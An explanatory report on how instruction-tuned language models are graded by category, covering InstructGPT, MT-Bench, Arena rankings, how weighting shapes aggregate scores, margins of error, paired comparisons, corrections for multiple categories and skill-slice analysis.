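# Category-level evaluation of instruction-tuned language models with LLM judges and human review

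## Instruction-tuned models and the ways their answers are graded

Category-level evaluation means scoring a language model separately on each kind of task, such as coding, mathematics or writing, and reporting those scores alongside or instead of a single overall score. An item is one question or task together with what a grader needs to grade an answer to it, such as the correct option or a list of criteria. A benchmark is a collection of items with a rule for scoring them. A category score is a model's result on the items of one kind, and an aggregate score combines the results on all items or all categories into one number.

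Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, describes its Intelligence Index in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index currently combines nine benchmarks in four categories, with each category worth a quarter of the total. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on this index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The overall score is the average of the four category scores, to within rounding, so it doesn't show how much they differ. Part of the difference may only mean that some of the benchmarks are harder than others.

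### What instruction tuning changes

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text from the internet. This training does not distinguish requests from other text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained this way, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a line like that on a web page could well continue that way. InstructGPT, a version with further training, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

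*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors first wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the imitating model by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, using the reward model's score as the reward. Some authors use "instruction tuning" only for the imitation step. In this report, an instruction-tuned model is any language model trained further, after its first training on text, to follow users' requests.

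Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Little of this gain came from new knowledge. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said it used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites a comparison of models before and after tuning, which found that most of the changed word choices were stylistic, such as transitional words, while the factual content came from the untuned model.

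Instruction tuning can improve a model on some tasks and make it worse on others. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) followed a code model through successive stages of tuning. A small amount of instruction data was enough to get the model to follow instructions, but the effects on other tasks varied and did not grow steadily with more data. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found that their models got worse on several older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until they mixed some of the original text prediction back into the training. A single average over all tasks can completely hide the fact that some improved while others got worse.

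An instruction-tuned model accepts almost any request in plain language, so people send it requests that have no single right answer. Contractors sorted a set of prompts from OpenAI's customers and found that 45.6% asked for generated text, such as a short story, and another 11.2% for brainstorming. Classification and question answering made up about 18%. Public benchmarks leaned towards those two categories, because their designers favoured tasks that a program could grade. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large collections of such tasks, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which biases the comparison somewhat in InstructGPT's favour. Still, training on easily graded tasks had not produced a model that was good at what customers asked for.

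### Three ways to grade an answer

Two requests help illustrate the available grading methods. The first, invented as an example, asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The second, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), asks for an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

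An **automatic check** is a program that compares an answer with something the program's author fixed in advance. For a multiple-choice question, that is an answer key. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Tests for a median function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 2, then supply 1, 2, 3, 4 and expect 2.5. A function that doesn't average the two middle values of an even-length list fails every time, and running the tests takes the tester almost no effort. But tests catch only the problems their author thought of. A function that sorts the user's own list in place to find the median would pass both tests, even though it changes the order of the user's data. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable.

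A program can check much less in the blog post. A script can check that every sentence starts with the letter A, but it would also pass a post that only repeated the word "Aloha" forty times. Zheng and colleagues judged it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade answers to such open-ended questions. They also rejected older metrics that measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer, which is a solution treated as correct. Such metrics can give a good post a low score, because two good posts about Hawaii may have almost no phrases in common.

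An **LLM judge** is a language model that grades or compares the answers of language models. It needs the request, the answer and written grading instructions, and sometimes a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria, often with points). Because nobody has to specify the right output beforehand, the judge can grade the blog post for liveliness as well as for the letter A, and it can mark down the median function for reordering the user's list, a fault the two tests missed.

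In the plain form of the method, the judge model can use only the text in the prompt and what it learned in training. It does not run the function, so it predicts whether the code works by reading it, and can easily miss an off-by-one error in the middle index. When grading the blog post, it may accept a festival that the evaluated model made up as a real local detail.

**Human graders** need time, instructions and usually pay. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for measuring what people prefer, but also exceptionally slow and costly. What graders can miss depends on their expertise. A crowd rater, meaning a member of the public or a paid worker without special training, can reasonably grade the travel post, since travel posts are written for people like that. A crowd rater who does not program can compare little more than the layout and the friendliness of the explanation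 when grading two median functions. An expert reviewer has professional or advanced training in the subject, here programming, and can run the function, find the reordered list and say whether it matters. Expertise helps less with the travel post, because a travel editor and a tourist may prefer different versions, and it is hard to see how either would be wrong.

Even an expert reviewer may not know what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors graded answers to prompts they had not written, so they could misread what the user intended. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues ran alongside their benchmark, the user is also the grader. A visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. However, visitors choose their own questions, and nobody checks whether they can tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

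### MT-Bench and the case for a new kind of test

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench in 2023 to test how far LLM judges could replace human ones. They wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling information out of a text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge of science and technology, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns, an opening request and a follow-up. In one mathematics question, the model first has to find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that gets the first turn right can use that result to answer the follow-up.

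OpenAI's GPT-4 graded each turn on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the 160 results to get the overall score. The same method also gives a score for each category, based on only ten questions.

The researchers wanted a new test because existing ones barely measured the effects of instruction tuning. They compared models on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The models included LLaMA, which had only its initial training, and two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was tuned on short pairs of instructions and answers, and Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared.

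| Model | Further training | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 52,000 instruction–answer pairs | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected data) | 3,000 conversation segments | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-13B | about 125,000 conversations | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Alpaca-13B, the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-13B, differs from it by only about one point on MMLU but scores 4.53 on MT-Bench, compared with 2.61 for LLaMA-13B. Going from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, by contrast, adds almost twelve points on MMLU and nothing on MT-Bench.

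Zheng and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both models answered correctly that the money supply increases, so both would get full marks under an answer key. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated the phrase about increasing the money supply three times, nearly word for word, while Vicuna-13B wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

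GPT-4, as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer and wrongly described it as accurate. The preference is hard to dispute, but the answer says that mortgage and car-loan rates rise after the Federal Reserve buys bonds, when such purchases ordinarily push interest rates down. An economist grading the answer would probably have marked the error.

That slip matters for the table too, because GPT-4 assigned every MT-Bench score in it. After training on only 3,000 conversation segments, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.74 to 5.95 on MT-Bench, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers and that people approximately prefer as well. The model could have become more useful, or the rise could partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences, and the scores alone cannot distinguish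 between these explanations.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now marks even MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as a legacy test. Current models are tested on long tasks, such as changing real software projects, carrying out research workflows on a computer, or producing reports from thousands of business files. Their work is graded by test suites, by LLM judges with rubrics, or by pairwise comparison, in which a judge or person picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Some benchmarks combine these methods. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, uses both tests and an LLM judge with a rubric to decide whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change.

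No settled procedure exists for checking the resulting scores. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026 and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Checking a category score means answering three questions. The first is whether the category measures a distinct ability, so that ten items labelled "reasoning" measure something that ten labelled "mathematics" do not. The second is whether the judge grades that category correctly, since it may do well on travel posts and badly on monetary policy. The third is whether the human reviewers agree with one another, since their verdicts are the standard for checking the judge. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened and trained agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

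## What category scores show that an average hides

An aggregate score is usually a weighted sum of category scores. If a model scores s₁, s₂, …, s_K in K categories, and the benchmark's designers give those categories weights w₁, w₂, …, w_K that add up to 1, the aggregate is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

An average combines a model's category scores using weights chosen by the evaluation's designers. When two models have different strengths, the choice of weights can determine which one has the higher average.

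Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in writing, while model B scores 70 and 75. A leads by 76 to 71 on a benchmark where 80% of the items are coding items (A's total is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60). With the same category scores, B leads by 74 to 64 if only 20% are coding items. If coding's share of the items is w, A's lead is 10w − 15(1 − w), or 25w − 15, so A comes first whenever coding makes up more than 60% of the items. At equal weights B wins by 72.5 to 70, which readers could easily misread as a slight advantage in both categories.

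A reversal like this can only happen if each model beats the other in at least one category. If A were ahead in both categories, no positive weights could put B first. So it's worth checking whether the leader leads in every category before relying on an overall ranking.

A designer who averages over all items gives the most weight to the category with the most items, sometimes without intending to. *From Rankings to Insights* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 3,343 requests in six domains, including 1,108 in writing and 245 in reasoning. An average over all requests would give writing 33% of the weight and reasoning 7%, while an average of the six domain scores would give each domain 17%.

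Deliberately chosen weights matter just as much. With its four categories weighted equally, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index. The same results would give 23.7 if coding counted for half and the other three categories shared the rest equally, or 30.9 if knowledge work counted for half instead.

The stated weights can also mislead readers about which categories determine a ranking. If models range from 20 to 80 in mathematics but only from 70 to 75 in writing, an equally weighted average will rank them almost entirely by mathematics.

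Someone choosing a model for a particular job can weight the categories to suit it, but only if the benchmark's designers publish the category scores. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument on behalf of developers. They criticise automatic benchmarks designed to reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking from a small set of questions, because these benchmarks favour common kinds of request and because developers can't work out what to fix from a single overall score.

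### Category win rates on MT-Bench

The 2023 results from MT-Bench show how much categories can differ. For each category, Zheng and colleagues calculated each model's average win rate against the other models they tested. A tie counts as a win for neither model, so the win rates in a category average less than 50%.

| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61.2% | 50.9% | 39.7% | 15.1% |
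| Roleplay | 67.9% | 60.6% | 39.2% | 15.1% |
| Reasoning | 49.3% | 32.6% | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.1% | 63.8% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| Coding | 56.3% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Extraction | 66.2% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 9.3% |
| Science and technology | 76.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 6.8% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 72.2% | 53.8% | 47.5% | 10.1% |
| Mean of the eight | 64.5% | 52.3% | 34.7% | 9.2% |

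Averaged over the eight categories, Vicuna-13B is about 18 points behind GPT-3.5, but the gap in most categories is quite different. In the humanities, Vicuna scored 47.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.8%, so a user who mostly asked about history might hardly have noticed the difference. In mathematics, Vicuna scored 18.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 63.8%.

Zheng and colleagues wrote that Vicuna was noticeably worse in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but the table only partly supports a split between technical and non-technical subjects. Vicuna trailed GPT-3.5 by 21 points in roleplay and 20 in extraction, compared with 18 in coding and 12.5 in reasoning. Only mathematics clearly stands out. With ten questions in each category, the order of the others could easily be due to chance.

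GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar overall win rates in mathematics (66.1% and 63.8%) and coding (56.3% and 55.0%), although GPT-4 was well ahead in nearly every other category. Zheng and colleagues warned against reading the similar rates as equal ability. The rates were close because both models failed some of the hard questions, but GPT-4 was still significantly better when the judge compared the two directly or scored their answers one at a time.

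A category score is itself an average over easy and hard items and over strong and weak opponents. Two good models can both beat weak opponents on the easy questions and fail the hardest ones, so only the questions in between separate them. To compare two strong models, testers should look at their head-to-head results or split the category by difficulty.

### Rankings by category in late 2026

Arena (2026), the successor to Chatbot Arena, publishes ratings based on users' votes, both overall and for particular kinds of request. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 20 points higher than another should win about 53% of direct comparisons, and one rated 100 points higher should win about 64%. The table gives ratings for 22 November 2026, with each model's rank in brackets. The columns for mathematics, creative writing, and software and IT come from Arena's separate rankings for those requests.

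| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 (1) | outside top 15 | 1,518 (4) | 1,549 (1) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 (2) | 1,537 (1) | 1,521 (2) | 1,548 (2) |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 (4) | 1,504 (13) | 1,488 (12) | 1,545 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 (5) | 1,518 (6) | 1,518 (3) | 1,534 (9) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 (8) | 1,509 (10) | 1,525 (1) | outside top 15 |
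| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 (9) | 1,530 (2) | 1,492 (9) | outside top 15 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, two versions of an Anthropic model, have the same overall rating, but 5.1 leads by 21 points in mathematics and 5.2 by 33 in creative writing. A user who saw only the overall ranking would have no reason to prefer either. Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, is not in the top 15 in mathematics, while Gemini 4 Argon is first or second in all four columns. Argon might be the safer choice for someone with mixed or unpredictable needs, despite ranking second overall.

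Users' choice of prompts in effect weights the categories in Arena's overall rating, although Arena's designers don't set weights themselves. Software and IT requests account for about a third of the 9.2 million votes, creative writing for about a sixth and mathematics for 8%. This weighting helps explain why Muse Wonder ranks fourth overall but 12th and 13th in two of the three categories here.

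Categories with similar names can test quite different things. The software ranking above uses votes on chat answers, while Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks models on real coding work they do as agents, using tools over many steps. On the same day, Fable 5.2 led that index by 107 points but was outside the top 15 for software requests in chat. As of 4 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the HTML section of Arena's ranking for building web apps by 18 points, though no OpenAI model had been in the overall chat top 15 in November. These results don't contradict each other, but a claim that a model is "best at coding" is ambiguous without the kind of coding.

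Other testers find that a model's rank depends heavily on the test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the model's rank on twenty tests, ranging from 1st of 143 models to 10th of 37. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5 was far ahead in software engineering but second to Gemini 3.5 Flash on a test of agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the gap between top models is shrinking. As overall scores converge, users have more reason to look at category scores, but testers need more test items to tell the models apart.

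A low category score sometimes reflects a model's restrictions more than its ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) describes how Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent tests. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. If a model would otherwise score 80 in every category but refuses every biology question, and biology is worth a tenth of the total, its aggregate falls to 72, the same as that of a model that scores 72 in every category. Only the category scores show that the model is useless for biology but as good as before for other work, such as writing fiction.

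Testers can handle such refusals in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when Fable 5's safeguards intervened, which happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score describes the service a customer would get, but it partly reflects Opus's answers. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models once on the tasks it had completed alone and once with the tasks where Opus had contributed. Publishing both figures seems better, since they measure different things.

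### Tuning, compression and test settings

An average can be especially misleading when a developer wants to know whether a change to a model helped. Suppose a round of tuning raises scores by 6 points in writing and 2 in knowledge, but lowers them by 1 point in reasoning and 7 in mathematics. The equally weighted average stays the same. InstructGPT is a real example of this kind, with losses in translation and reading comprehension.

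More tuning data can raise a model's score on one kind of test and barely change it on another. Zheng and colleagues trained versions of Vicuna-7B on different selections of shared conversations, ranging from 4.8 million to 370 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The model trained on the largest selection scored 47.1% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on the smallest, but their MT-Bench scores were nearly the same, at 6.00 and 5.95. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have concluded that the extra data made almost no difference. Size wasn't the only difference between the two sets, because the smallest contained specially selected conversations and the researchers trained on it for more passes.

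Compression can also have uneven effects. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run or small enough for a phone, for example by storing its parameters less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that small models can match much bigger ones on many datasets but fall much further behind on others. A developer who tests a compressed model only on datasets where it matches the bigger one won't notice the loss.

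One experiment tested eleven models, from 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, on five datasets. An LLM judge graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Most of the models did well on LongFact, which asks factual trivia questions, and most struggled on SciCode, which asks for scientific programs. On MedQA, which asks for medical diagnoses, results differed widely between models. A developer could therefore learn little from a trivia test about whether a small model could replace a large one in medicine. However, the experiment mostly compared different models, so it does not isolate the effect of compression. That would require testing the same model on the same items before and after compression.

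Ashley and colleagues also asked each model to predict its grade before it answered. The small models typically did no better than random guessing, but their predictions improved greatly when the researchers gave each one a "report card" with its most common grade on each dataset. One grade per dataset is very crude information, so this is decent evidence that you can predict a lot about how well a model will do from the kind of task. Fine-tuning the small models to predict their grades also helped, again with large differences between datasets. SciCode was the only dataset where the two methods often failed, and the researchers suspected that their judge wasn't capable enough to grade scientific code.

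Finer divisions don't always add as much information. Within MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions, the grades varied less between subjects than between models. Splitting scores into law, physics and history may reveal less than splitting them into trivia, diagnosis and programming, because all exam questions require much the same kind of performance.

Test settings can also create a category gap. Ashley and colleagues limited reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, to 24,576 tokens. Because of that limit, some of them did poorly on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A reader who didn't know about the limit might conclude that these models were weak at mathematics.

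### How uncertain a category score is

Splitting a benchmark into categories leaves fewer items per score, which makes each score less certain. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). It measures how much the score would typically vary if the designers drew a new set of similar items. The 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side.

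The margin is widest when p is near 50%. The table gives it for several numbers of items, along with the margin for the difference between two models, assuming their results are independent. The margin for the difference is about 1.4 times as wide because both scores contribute error.

| Independent items | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points |
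| 19 | ±22 | ±32 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±14 |
| 245 | ±6 | ±9 |
| 500 | ±4 | ±6 |
| 1,108 | ±3 | ±4 |

An MT-Bench category has 10 questions. The rows for 245 and 1,108 match the smallest and largest domains in Wang and colleagues' test set. The requests in that set also have 2,082 finer tags, such as a style of writing, and each tag covers at least 19 requests so that the results will be representative. But with 19 pass-or-fail items, a model that scores 50% could plausibly have a true pass rate from 28% to 72%. Wang and colleagues' judge gives graded scores, which can be less noisy than passes and fails, but 19 requests are still very few. Methods such as skill-slices and EvalTree also sort items into fine-grained skills, so they face the same trade-off between detail and certainty.

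Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. When scores are near 50%, a category needs roughly 770 items per model before a five-point gap between two models exceeds its margin of error, and few benchmarks have that many in every category.

With ten items, even the formula is unreliable, because it assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. A model that passes nine out of ten scores 90% plus or minus 19, an interval that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, gives 60% to 98%. The simple formula is least reliable when a model passes every item, because the standard error is then zero. Vals AI lists Fable 5.1 at 100.00% on one test, with a margin of ±0.00. No finite test can justify that much certainty about new items. For ten passes out of ten, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

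If models A and B from the start of this section were tested on 100 items per category, A's 10-point lead in coding would have a margin of error of 12 points, so it could be chance. B's 15-point lead in writing would slightly exceed its margin of 13. The difference in their relative strengths is the sum of the two leads, 25 points, with a margin of about 17.5. The data would therefore support the claim that A does better relative to B in coding than in writing, but would not establish that A is better than B at coding.

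Ratings based on votes also have margins of error. In Arena's creative writing ranking from March 2026, the margin was ±18 points for a model with 1,144 votes and ±9 for one with 5,602. The first-placed model could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to eighth. Small categories have wider margins. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) included one ranking with 51,497 votes across 176 models. Its leader had 377 votes, a margin of ±33 points and a plausible rank anywhere from first to 23rd. In another LMArena ranking from that month, the leader had 179 votes and could have ranked 38th.

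The March margins give a rough idea of how seriously to take the reversal between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. If each rating had a margin of ±18, the difference between two ratings would have a margin of about 25, which the 33-point gap in writing exceeds but the 21-point gap in mathematics does not. If each rating had a margin of ±9, the margin for the difference would be about 13, and both gaps would comfortably exceed it. There is stronger evidence that the models' relative strengths differ, since the two gaps add up to 54 points and the margin for that sum would be 36 even with ratings at ±18.

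Small leads can also change quickly. On 20 November, Fable 5.2 led Arena's creative writing ranking by 9 points. Two days and about 6,000 votes later, its lead was 4 points.

All these margins account only for chance in which items or votes were sampled. An LLM judge's grading mistakes add further error, and testing more items won't remove a consistent bias.

### Comparing models on the same items

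The margins for differences above treat the two models' results as unrelated. Testers usually give both models the same items, so they can get narrower margins by comparing the results item by item. Only the items that one model passes and the other fails are evidence of which model is better.

Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 100 coding items. A passes 60 and B passes 50, including 15 that only A passes and 5 that only B passes. If b and c are these last two counts and n is the number of items, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which here is √19/100, or 4.4 points. A's 10-point lead then has a 95% margin of error of 8.5 points, so the interval excludes zero. Without pairing the results by item, the margin would be 13.7 points, and the same lead could be due to chance.

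Pairing helps because the models tend to fail the same items. If A alone had passed 30 items and B alone 20, the lead would still be 10 points, but the paired margin would be 13.7, the same as the unpaired margin. This split is what we would expect if the two models' results on each item were independent.

Mercor reported 49.6% ± 3.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.0% ± 4.1 for Fable 5 on its agent test. If the two results are independent and the margins are at the 95% level, the 4.6-point difference has a margin of about 5.7 points, so the overall scores don't show that Gemini was better. Item-by-item results might settle the question, which is a good reason to publish them.

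Vote-based rankings offer less scope for this because an analyst can't compare several models' results item by item, as on a fixed benchmark. The two models in an Arena vote answer the same prompt, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 such comparisons, notes that different pairs of models almost never share a prompt.

### Repeated runs and related turns

The formulas also assume that every result is independent, but many benchmarks count related results as separate items. MT-Bench's 20 graded turns in each category come from ten questions, and a model that misunderstands the opening request will often do badly on the follow-up too. If the two turns always succeeded or failed together, the 20 grades would contain only as much information as ten. With a correlation of 0.5 between turns, they would contain as much information as about 13 independent grades.

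Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. The runs covered 21 tasks, or three runs per task, and the model solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of its five failures must therefore have come from the one task it never solved.

If all 63 runs were independent, the margin would be about 7 points. Averaging the runs for each task and then calculating the error across the 21 tasks gives 10 or 11 points, depending on how the other two failures were distributed. The upper end again exceeds 100%, so the simple formula isn't ideal here either. Repeating runs is still useful for measuring how reliably a model solves a given task, but it can't show how the model would do on different tasks.

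The same correction applies when several items use the same document, codebase or template. The tester should group the related items and calculate the error across groups.

### Looking at many categories at once

The more categories someone compares, the more likely it is that at least one difference will look real by chance. Suppose two models are equally good in all eight MT-Bench categories, and a tester runs an independent test in each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With twenty tests, it is about 64%. Testing two equal models on all 2,082 of Wang and colleagues' tags would produce about 104 false findings on average.

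The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight categories, each difference has to pass at 0.625%, which raises the margin from 1.96 to about 2.73 standard errors. A's paired lead in coding, 15 items to 5, has a probability of about 4% under chance, so it would pass if coding were the only planned test but fails as the largest of eight differences.

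The correction can be too strict when results in different categories are related, as they usually are. The Holm method is somewhat less strict and gives the same protection. It applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result, then a slightly easier one to the next, and stops at the first failure. With hundreds of fine-grained tags, it may make more sense to treat any striking difference as a lead and test it again on new items. The largest of many observed gaps tends to shrink on a second test, because luck probably helped make it the largest.

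Published category winners often lead by very small margins. AutoBench, which uses LLM judges, reported "a surprise upset" in mathematics in its fourth run. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.31, Gemini 3 Pro 4.30 and GPT-5.1 4.29. In creative writing, Gemini 3 Pro won by 4.46 to 4.45. Gaps of 0.01 seem unlikely to hold on a new set of questions, let alone after a correction for the number of categories.

### When to report a difference

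To compare two models by category, a tester should choose the categories before seeing the results and run both models on the same items under the same settings. The tester should then average the scores within each group of repeated runs, turns or other related items, so that each independent question contributes one difference between the models. The next step is to calculate a confidence interval for the average difference in each category, widened for the number of categories compared. If the interval excludes zero, the tester can reasonably report that one model did better in that category. With only a few dozen questions, an exact test is safer than the usual margin of error.

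The published result should include the size of the difference, its confidence interval and the number of independent questions. With enough questions, a one-point gap can be statistically significant and still be too small for any user to notice.

To show that two models change order between categories, an evaluation needs a statistically significant difference in each category, with a different model ahead in each. This takes more evidence than showing that the models' relative strengths differ, which only requires testing whether the gap between them changes from one category to the other. A clear lead in one category and an unclear lead in the other doesn't establish either claim.

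When the difference between two models' scores in a category could be due to chance, the tester can still publish both scores with their margins of error, but should say that the test did not separate the models in that category, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equal. A test with ten questions could easily miss even a large real difference.

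## Where categories come from and whether they name separate abilities

A tester can show that one model beats another on the items labelled "reasoning" without showing that reasoning is a separate ability. The label may group items by subject, by format or by the purpose of the test, and models may pass or fail them for reasons unrelated to that grouping. So it helps to know who chose the labels and how.

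### Authors' categories, labelled prompts and discovered categories

In the simplest case, benchmark designers choose the categories and then write items to fit, as Zheng and colleagues did for MT-Bench. Readers know the categories in advance, and the designers can put as many items as they need in each. But a label may describe a test's purpose more than the ability needed to solve it. HELM, a large collection of tests, lists the BBQ test under "bias" because BBQ checks whether models fall back on stereotypes. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) relabelled HELM's tasks by the main cognitive ability each one requires, and put BBQ under inductive reasoning.

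Real users' requests arrive without labels, so testers have a model add them. Wang and colleagues did this for SCAN, the framework that produced their set of 3,343 requests. A language model labelled prompts from Chatbot Arena with a domain, such as coding or roleplay, and finer tags. It also checked the prompts against seven quality criteria, and the researchers kept about 31,000 that met at least four. Labels like these reflect what people ask for. However, many requests, such as a limerick about a Python bug, fit more than one category, and the label the model assigns determines which category's score each one counts towards.

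Researchers can also have a model read the items and then propose categories. This can find groups that no benchmark author planned. But a language model can write a plausible name for almost any group of items, even if they have little in common.

Categories also differ in whether they describe a topic or a skill. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, distinguish what an item is about from the skills needed to solve it. Suppose one question asks how many grams of water form when 10 grams of methane burn, another asks which element has the symbol W, and a third asks how to scale a recipe from four people to seven. The first two are about chemistry, but the methane and recipe questions both require proportional arithmetic, while the element question requires only recall. A model that is bad at proportions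 would get a middling chemistry score, and nobody could tell why from the score alone.

### Skill-slices

Moayeri and colleagues looked for skills in worked solutions, because an item's wording often doesn't show what solving it involves. They took about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, most of which combine text with images, and had GPT-4o solve each item step by step, using one skill per step. After each step, GPT-4o listed the skill under several names, from broad to narrow. For one step in a question about sheet music, it listed perception, visual recognition, symbol identification and treble clef recognition.

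The researchers then grouped the items that shared a label and called each group a skill-slice. GPT-4o had produced 128,000 different labels, but nearly all were too rare to be useful. After the researchers merged near-synonyms, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation", 332 slices contained at least 100 items each. Pooling the benchmarks helped a lot, because a skill that is rare in one benchmark often appears in others.

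To check the labels, the researchers showed three other models each item with its own labels mixed with an equal number of unrelated ones. The models judged 94.1% of the items' own labels relevant, and people who checked a smaller sample of 640 labels accepted 95.7%. The labels were about as accurate on items that GPT-4o, the labelling model, had answered wrongly. This matters because a useful test should include items that the labelling model gets wrong.

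Relevance is a fairly loose criterion, though. Each item has about 15 labels on average, and arithmetic can be relevant to a chemistry question that models fail because they don't know the chemistry.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of 2024, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another on these items. Yet Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two, on average, at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These are among the largest gaps in hundreds of slices, so chance probably inflated them. Nearly all of Gemini's greatest relative weaknesses concerned law, but the legal slices probably share many of the same items, so they aren't independent evidence of a general weakness in law.

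Routing is a better test because it uses the skill scores to predict results on other items. For each item, the researchers calculated how well each model did on the relevant skills in all the other items, giving more weight to rarer skills, and used the answer from the model with the best record. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using any one of the three models throughout, and by 3.5% to 6.8% on MMLU-Pro. If the models' strengths had been due to chance, their past record on a skill would not have predicted their results on the next item. The result doesn't establish that skills predict better than topics, since sending law questions to a model other than Gemini would capture some of the gain.

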